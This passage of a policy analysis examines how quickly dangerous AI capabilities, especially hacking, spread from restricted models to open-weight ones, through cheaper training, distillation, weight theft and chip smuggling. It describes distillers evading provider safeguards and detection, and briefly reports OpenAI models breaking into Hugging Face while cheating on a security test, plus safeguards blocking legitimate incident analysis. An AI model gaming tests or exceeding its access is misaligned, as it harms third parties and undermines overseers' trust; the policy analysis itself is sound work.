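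These differences don't cancel out, so an average of all the estimates would be meaningless. The best supported estimate of the lag is about four months for short tasks. The lag is more like seven months for long attacks, and in the summer of 2026 it was longer still for building exploits against hardened software. In November, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking, which fits that range.

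### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 under a scheme called Project Glasswing, is the best test of these numbers. If AISI's lag of four to seven months holds, an open equivalent should appear between August and November 2026. Anthropic's forecast of six to 24 months puts it between October 2026 and April 2028.

There was good reason to expect the later part of that window. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. On the old trend, ordinary closed models would have reached its level around November 2026. If open models followed four to seven months later, they would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. AISI had measured its lag against closed models from before Mythos Preview's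 jump, so its figure suits a typical new model better than an exceptional one.

The jump may also have been less exceptional than it looked. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and slightly beat Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, so the trend may have steepened. Distillation can also speed up developers of open models.

How far downloadable models trail Mythos Preview depends on which ability is compared. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build something that exploits it. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, an article on a security news site, reported on 1 July that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos in targeted tests of flaw detection. That was under three months after the restriction, sooner than any of the forecasts. But the same model scored 24.4% on ExploitBench.

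A social media post embedded in Mediafax's article lists ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. If those scores are comparable with the institutes' figures, Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview at the end of July, and also behind the other two. The post is a weak source for such an important comparison, but the gap is consistent with Kimi K3's failure to take full control in any of the 41 tasks.

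Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 next, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. Counting Epoch's lag of six to seven months back from the end of August leads to the closed models of late January and February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from November leads to April or May, which would make GLM-5.3 roughly equal to Mythos Preview. Irregular's tests favour the earlier date, since GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 scenarios and, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes, still trailed the leading models.

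The November test by Vals is the strongest evidence that an open model equivalent to Mythos Preview had arrived. DeepSeek came within eight points of a restricted OpenAI model that is newer than Mythos Preview and presumably better. But the test measured the ability to move through simulated networks, which open models had been improving at since the summer. It does not show that DeepSeek can write the kind of exploits that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

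By the end of November 2026, open models had probably matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws and had matched or come close to it at working through an undefended network. None of these tests shows a match at exploiting hardened software. The prediction that open models would catch up between August and November was right for part of the capability and probably too early for the rest.

Anthropic's range also still holds, but it is so wide that it could hardly be proven wrong before 2028. A hospital or a water company can't plan around a window of a year and a half. It would do better to assume the early end, because an attacker doesn't need a model as capable as Mythos Preview to break into old, unpatched software.

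### What publication changes, and what a download does not give

Since anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights and nobody can recall them, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Publishing a dangerous model is therefore a much harder mistake to correct than withholding a safe one. A developer that withholds a model needlessly can publish it a month later, and the researchers and businesses who wanted to run it themselves lose only a month's benefit. Once a dangerous model is published, a government could still ban further distribution, but it would have to track down copies on private machines in other countries. Any control on open weights thus has to work before release. Z.ai's two weeks were short compared with the lag, but they came before release, the only time a delay could have any effect.

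When open models catch up to a restricted model's capability, some attackers still won't be able to use it, because the largest open models need so much memory. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, the combined memory of about two dozen of the largest gaming cards. Compressing them to half a byte each would cut that to about a dozen cards but reduce the model's quality somewhat. Someone with only a few gaming cards can download GLM-5.2 but can't run it at a useful speed.

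An attacker can rent a machine or pay a company that hosts the model. AISI estimated that a full run through its network test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for either of the two Claude models, so money is no obstacle. The company he rents from could notice what he is doing, but there are many such companies and he needs only one that doesn't look. Small models are also improving. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about a twenty-seventh as many parameters as GLM-5.2, scored 68% on CyberBench, only four points below GLM-5.3. A model of that size fits on a single large gaming graphics card.

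It is harder to say how much skill an attacker still needs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* tested publicly available models on a set of hacking puzzles, using plain prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The models solved each puzzle in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Some of the puzzles had defeated both novices and fairly advanced users who had only 2025 chatbots to help them. RAND tested rented models, but an open model that matches them a few months later would presumably do the same for someone who can set it up.

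Puzzles have a known solution, though, and nobody is defending them. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. He also said many of the AI-written exploits found in real attacks weren't very good yet. A person still has to pick a target worth attacking, notice when the model is wrong and turn access into money.

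That work also takes time, because a careful attacker has to learn to use a new model and then go slowly. AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can try things at full speed that would get an intruder thrown out of a real company's network. TechInformed makes this point about Kimi K3, whose completed attack showed that it could finish the route under test conditions but not how reliably it could attack corporate networks.

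The lag therefore gives the earliest date at which attackers could have the capability. The damage probably comes somewhat later, depending on who they are. A criminal group with experienced hackers and rented servers may need only days or weeks to cause it, while a beginner may need much longer or never manage it.

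## Estimating how fast a fixed capability becomes cheap to train

An attacker who finds no published model good enough for his purpose could in principle train his own, and the cost falls every year. Better chips account for some of the fall, but most of it comes from algorithmic efficiency, which means developers reach the same ability with less computing because they use better methods and training data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two effects. Hardware determines how many calculations a sum of money buys, and algorithms determine the level of performance those calculations produce. Training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every two years, which alone would have cut the cost to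 around $250. Better methods must explain most of the remaining fiftyfold drop.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz and his co-authors describe two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year. In their illustration, a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual each keep their training budget constant. The large company reaches a given dangerous ability first, the medium-sized company reaches it after methods improve, and the individual reaches it last. By then the large company is far ahead of both.

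Because of the access effect, any control that keeps a fixed capability scarce by making it expensive to train will eventually stop working. The performance effect helps regulators, because new dangerous abilities will usually appear first at the few companies that spend the most, and officials who test those companies' models get advance notice. These companies also spend more each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

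They also describe cases that this oversight would miss. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen. A task can also have a performance ceiling, above which a better model is no more useful. If a model already explains how to make a known virus as well as an expert could, the leading developers gain nothing more on that task while everyone else catches up. A better model may not be enough for a defender, since a strong protein predictor may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

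The access effect also depends on methods spreading. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders who don't know the leading developers' methods have to rediscover them, hire someone who knows them or wait for a leak, so keeping methods secret is a form of control at the source.

### How researchers estimate the pace

Researchers usually state the pace as a yearly factor. A factor of 3 means that matching a given ability takes a third as much computing after one year. The standard historical estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is roughly 3. This is the same pace as the halving every eight months used to calculate the nine-year wait for the man with eight chips. The data cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress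 (v2)*, a forum post, compares this estimate with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 that other researchers derived from the falling price of using open models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models with no test in common. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they used Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each generation in several sizes with the same methods. Across three generations, ability rose on average by 0.168 points whenever computing grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. Among the most capable models of their day, ability at a constant amount of computing rose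 by 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e to the power 1.77 is about 6.

The Llama figure is the weak point, since it rests on twelve models. The yearly factor is 4 for Llama 2 alone and 20 for Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and his co-authors also left out models distilled from stronger ones, to isolate the relation between computing power and ability.

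That choice makes sense for forecasting the frontier, but not for estimating how soon a latecomer could match an existing model, since the latecomer may well train on the stronger model's answers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress for the latecomer's case. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff study how governments could restrain AI. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less computing than any before them. The weighted average of the slopes implies that the computing needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of nearly 60 a year, while the median implies a factor of 16.

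These figures depend heavily on which models lie on the line. At one score the yearly factor was 2, and at another it was 30,000. A critic in the comments on MIRI's post suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Removing both lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic also objected that newer models are better tuned to the tests, and that many of them do more calculation when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, for one level of ability MIRI expected a twentyfold fall over the next year, and the critic expected a fall of about thirteenfold. MIRI's overall estimate for catching up was also 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

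The newest general estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. Ho reviewed the literature, including his own papers, and gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He accepts the criticism that the 2024 paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer figure as of late November. In October, Tadepalli (2026) needed a rate for a model of AI systems improving themselves in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

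An actor with little money might gain less than these averages imply, because some methods save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones. In an experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. As a fixed capability takes less computing to train, each further improvement applies to a smaller run, so the savings may shrink. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with limited computing might develop methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

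*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best result achievable with a given amount of pre-training on six tests. On four of the tests, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If the yearly factor were 10 for every skill, later models should have exceeded most of the old limits, although scores near the top of a test leave little room to show it. Help with pathogens may not get cheaper at the same pace as general test scores, and none of these estimates measures it directly.

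### From a yearly factor to a date

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs C today, that an actor has a budget of B, and that the cost falls by a factor f every year. After t years the cost is C divided by f to the power t. The actor can afford the model when that equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

years. For a model that costs $100 million, somewhat more than RAND's figure for GPT-4, the formula gives these waiting times.

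| Yearly factor | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The highest value of f in the table is twenty times the lowest, but the longest wait is less than four times the shortest, because the formula uses the logarithm of f. Raising f from 3 to 6 brings the $1 million date forward by more than a year and a half, while raising it from 16 to 60 brings it forward by about half a year. The date therefore depends more on whether the true figure is 3 or 10 than on whether it is 20 or 60.

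Cheaper chips shorten the wait. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a yearly factor of 3 becomes about 4.2, and the wait until the model costs $1 million to train drops from 4.2 years to 3.2. But the formula leaves out the cost of data, failed runs and engineers who know how to keep a large cluster working, which lengthens the wait for a group training its own model. These engineers are scarce, and a terrorist group would have trouble hiring them.

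Open models trail closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months, and even on the fastest estimate, training costs fall slowly compared with that lag. Seven months after a $100 million model appears, matching it would still cost about $53 million if costs fall by a factor of 3 a year, or $9 million if they fall by a factor of 60. Most non-state actors will be able to get a comparable published model long before they can afford to train one, so the cost of training matters to them mainly because it determines who else can train a model and publish it.

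This matters if the leading developers agree not to publish models that help novices make pathogens. The agreement lasts only until someone outside it can afford to train an equivalent model and is willing to release it. After two years, a $100 million model would cost an outsider $11 million if training costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, $1 million at a factor of 10, and less than $30,000 at a factor of 60. At the slowest rate, governments would need to watch a limited number of well-funded companies. At the fastest, they would have to watch almost every university department and start-up with rented chips, and a single hobbyist who disliked the agreement could end it. Keeping pathogen help from the public for two years therefore looks feasible at the slow end of the estimates and doubtful at the fast end, unless much of the fast progress comes from copying restricted models and their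 developers can stop the copying.

### Why compute thresholds in law decay

Lawmakers often decide which rules apply to a model by the amount of computing used to train it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models that may pose a systemic risk at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) proposes a much stricter use of the same measure, and wants governments to be able to prohibit training runs above a threshold and to gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. Such a threshold works only if dangerous models can't be trained on small clusters.

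Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. If an ability takes 10^25 operations today and that requirement falls sixfold a year, it will take less than 5 × 10^22 in three years. That is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3, and 29 organisations had already trained models with more than that by the count Bernardi and her co-authors cite. A threshold that followed the capability down would have to cover all of them. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and their size grows about fivefold a year. A threshold that stays at 10^25 will therefore apply to more and more ordinary models while missing models that have the ability lawmakers worried about but took less compute to train. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier and keep lowering it to follow a fixed capability, so one number can't do both for long.

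In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used public scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Size determines what it takes to run a model rather than to train one. Puri then simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten graphics chips of a type that the United States does not restrict, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, were enough for any of these campaigns. Common business and academic jobs, such as predicting protein structures or training a product recommendation system, took more computing than the attacks did, so lowering the limit enough to stop the attacks would stop that work too.

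This is strong evidence against using compute limits to prevent fraud and fake media, but weaker evidence about pathogens or attacks on infrastructure, which may need more capable models. Puri also assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would be capable enough, and notes that nobody has fully proven this.

Barnett accepts that a threshold has to fall over time and concludes that governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. They could regularly interview researchers about their work, but a state could evade this by hiding a military laboratory. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through computing hardware would probably become infeasible. Barnett thinks preventing such a model from being trained is far easier than containing it afterwards,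 because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. This mostly supports acting early on the frontier, since prevention is no longer possible for a capability that several companies have already trained.

### Abilities that a model gains after training

A threshold has a further weakness that would remain even if algorithmic progress stopped. It measures what a developer put into a model, and users can get more out of the same model later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such improvements non-model gains and describe three kinds:

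- Inference gain comes from more computing at the time of use, for example by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers. With one such technique, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini.
- Systems gain comes from tools and from software that directs the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown software flaw.
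- Asset gain comes from something that few people have, such as classified data on pathogens. Earlier research found that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

Testing a model before release can therefore miss what it will be able to do a year later, and the threshold for testing can leave some models untested. The gains also narrow the gap between restricted and downloadable models. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Once someone has developed the software that directs a model, copying it costs almost nothing.

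These gains help different people. Asset gain mostly benefits governments, since few others hold classified data. A malicious beginner is unlikely to build a good system, though he may be able to download one. Inference gain costs money each time the model is used. Barnett points out that if reaching a dangerous level takes a lot of computing at the time of use, it may be possible only on large clusters that governments could already be monitoring.

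Goemans and colleagues would keep rules based on the model and add duties for cloud providers and for companies that build systems on top of models. They also want developers to estimate what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. Cloud providers could notice an attacker who rents many chips to make a weak model perform like a strong one. Against an attacker who runs a small model on his own machine, Goemans and colleagues rely on making society more resilient.

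## Copying closed models through distillation and theft

How long a dangerous capability stays scarce depends partly on whether developers can stop rivals from copying their closed models, either through distillation or by stealing the weights.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely use the technique to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that covertly distil a rival's model in breach of that rival's terms of service.

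*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours strict chip controls, describes four ways a developer can use a teacher model to train a student model. The teacher can write and solve new practice problems, lay out its reasoning step by step for the student to imitate, remove errors and duplicates from other training data, and grade the student's attempts at hard tasks. Grading takes a capable model when the work is hard to check, such as a large program rewritten in another language.

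The student can learn from the teacher only through the answers the teacher gives. If a provider blocks requests for working exploits, the student's developer collects few examples of them. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the developer has to trick the model into revealing it. The student also needs a lot of training of its own. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, the student's gains depend partly on how many answers its developer collects and how much compute the developer has. The brief warns that a student can acquire the teacher's core abilities without its safety measures.

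Distillation also requires continuing access to the teacher model. A provider can't take back answers that a rival has already collected, but those answers don't capture the new abilities of later models, and a teacher that grades the student's answers has to be available while the student trains. TechInformed reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during one distillation campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider that finds the accounts used for distillation can therefore cut off their access before the student has learned everything it could. This no longer helps once the student's developer has published the student's weights, because other companies can then distil from the published model without anyone's permission.

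Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, including those the provider withholds from customers. The thief can remove the model's refusals, read the reasoning that the provider hid, and ask as many questions as their chips allow, and nobody can cut off their access. Unless they also steal the next model and the methods for building it, those are all they lack.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

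American companies suspected distillation before 2026. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million, so DeepSeek's share was very small. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts.

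By September the total was nearly 200 million. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the four largest developers it names.

| Developer | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
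| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that February's 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to teach its R1 model by example, and says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large, though that is still a lot of training data. An equal three-way split also overstates DeepSeek's share, which by Anthropic's count was smaller than the R1 data.

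The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much the student models learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude, and that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 in ten days and showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. Those exchanges can serve as training data, but a model learns less from each one than from a question chosen for training. The counts also come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. The American government has sided with Anthropic, though. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

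In July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios had already said the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop the model. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation, switching between methods of access to avoid detection, and using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened to sanction Moonshot and put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that American firms can't supply without a licence. Moonshot said K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

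The threat was not very credible. AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* had reported in June that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List the year before, but that officials held the additions back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing and had added no one since the previous October. In November the Commerce Department restricted compute instead, requiring licences for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of it to Chinese companies. Neither The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, nor VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), from 3 December, mentions sanctions on Moonshot or an Entity List designation.

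### How much of the progress is copied

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. OpenAI is one of the alleged victims of distillation and would gain from a crackdown, so his doubt carries some weight. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that changes in training methods are making it less important.

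CNAS replies that companies in one of China's most competitive markets wouldn't go to so much trouble if distillation didn't help. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation clearly improved a model on particular tests. But it concedes that nobody outside these companies can measure the overall effect, because that would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

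Kimi K3 did very well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few exploits. The explanation also fits K3's better results in the simulated network, since ordinary programming work also teaches a model to use tools and follow a long plan.

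The news site inferred this, but the two government institutes that ran the tests did not. Moonshot may simply have put its limited compute into skills that customers pay for. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese models in general, which do better on programming than on abstract puzzles. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart because both fit that pattern.

Better evidence comes from what happened after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defenses. People familiar with the two companies told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's development and helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November. If distillation contributed almost nothing, losing it shouldn't have delayed anyone. But these sources are anonymous, and the new compute rule could delay the same models further. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built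 on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times that size. If that is true, it supports Ball and Lambert.

Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA an explanation that fits most of this. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage when a developer refines a model for particular tasks, so losing it delays the updates between flagship releases. The flagships depend on large pre-training runs and therefore on compute. Distillation probably explains a good part of how quickly Chinese developers improve a given model, but much less of how strong a model they can build.

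### What can be done about distillation

After the White House accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic, a Semafor editor argued that you "can't stop software at the border" and should harden your own defenses (Semafor, *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*). The argument is good for published weights but weaker for distillation, because the teacher model stays on its provider's servers and the provider can read every request it answers. The practical difficulty is telling which requests belong to a distillation campaign.

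Identity checks are the obvious remedy for distillation, but resellers have learned to get around them. CNAS describes a market of "transfer stations", mostly in Hong Kong and Singapore, that sell Chinese customers access to blocked American models through other people's accounts. One lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses. According to ASIS International, a House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through such intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their checks. Many customers also reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to share their questions or the answers with the model's developer. This protects customers such as hospitals and law firms, but it also hides distillation campaigns from the developer. Stricter checks would require ordinary customers to hand over more documents, and some honest customers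 in Asia would lose access.

Rate limits do even less on their own. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made almost three million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A software company running AI agents could easily make that many. If Anthropic had capped every account at 200 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts to match that volume. CNAS describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

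Detecting distillation from the prompts looks more promising, because a reseller can hide the customer's identity but has to pass on the question. Alibaba attached the same instruction to every request so that Claude would expose its reasoning, and providers can search for that kind of pattern. CNAS wants companies to share digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, as internet platforms do with terrorist material, so that they can spot a campaign spread over several providers. Uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law has slowed this sharing. Monitoring also requires software to examine every customer's prompts, and it will sometimes cut off legitimate customers who ask many similar questions.

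A provider can also guard a model's most dangerous abilities more closely than the rest. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, found the defenses harder to break and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Fable in June, so the defenses left Zhipu copying a model about four months older. These defenses also do the clearest harm to honest users. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to help analyse the intrusion, but safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

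A closed model's refusals won't keep hacking skill from rivals for long. A simulated break-in either works or fails, so a developer can train a model by trial and error with automatic grading, without copying the closed model's answers. Advice on growing a virus can't be checked automatically without a laboratory. The closed model's answers are probably worth more there and its refusals protect more, although a rival's model can also learn a good deal from published papers.

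These defenses can probably lengthen the open-weight lag by a few months if the leading American providers act together. The defenses of 2025 and early 2026 didn't hold it steady. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank while the distillation campaigns grew. The stronger defenses that followed seem to have had some effect by the autumn, and Chan expects the lag to widen in the near term. But Reuters' sources say that Moonshot, finding Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to use, has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's. If one provider with a strong model stays lax, the others' efforts mostly change which model gets copied. Even a united effort would leave published Chinese models available to distill from, so it could not give defenders the two years they would want against pathogens.

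### Stealing the weights

RAND defines five security levels for model weights. The third should stop crime syndicates and insiders, and the fourth should stop routine operations by the best state hacking agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security for its strongest model to roughly the third level. It said the measures should stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but excluded from that claim states that target the company specifically and the most sophisticated insiders.

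Large models are harder to steal because their files take longer to copy. If the servers holding a model as large as GLM-5.2 limited unapproved outgoing traffic to one gigabyte an hour, copying it would take a month, giving security staff that long to notice. Anthropic's measures in 2025 included limits of this kind. They slow down the company's own researchers, who need more approvals, but ordinary customers don't notice them. Every serious defense against distillation, by contrast, inconveniences some users.

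Most of the publicly known intrusions, including the one that reached Mythos through a vendor, let outsiders use a model without obtaining its weights. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that had resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models, which customers used to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Secrets about methods leak as well. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies. Weights have also leaked. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the file for anyone to download.

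The Llama case is closer to what a government trying to stop terrorists should fear. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep quiet, since publishing the file would reveal the theft and give the advantage away, but a disgruntled employee or an activist has no such reasons. Keeping that person from taking the file is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, and a company can do most of it alone by limiting who can reach the weights and requiring a second person's approval to copy them.

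## What chip and cloud controls can still restrict

A company that copies a closed model's answers still needs chips to train its own model on them, and many more for the pre-training run that largely determines how strong the model can be. Developers also need methods and data, but only computing power comes as heavy goods that pass through customs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could check a ban on such research, describes chips and data centers as the only input with a notable physical footprint.

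Few companies make AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power between 2022 and 2025. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 data-center chip that can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A handful of manufacturers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, make all the most advanced chips. Large clusters are also hard to hide, because 100,000 H100s, at up to 700 watts each, draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

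Small clusters are harder to control. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

### How computing power gets past the controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers bring some in through third countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power inside the country.

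Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted that total for doubtful cases and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales and got 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the detection rate in the first estimate is a guess. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

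The export-end count also depends heavily on two cases, which supply nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips have an innocent explanation, the alleged total falls by about 40%.

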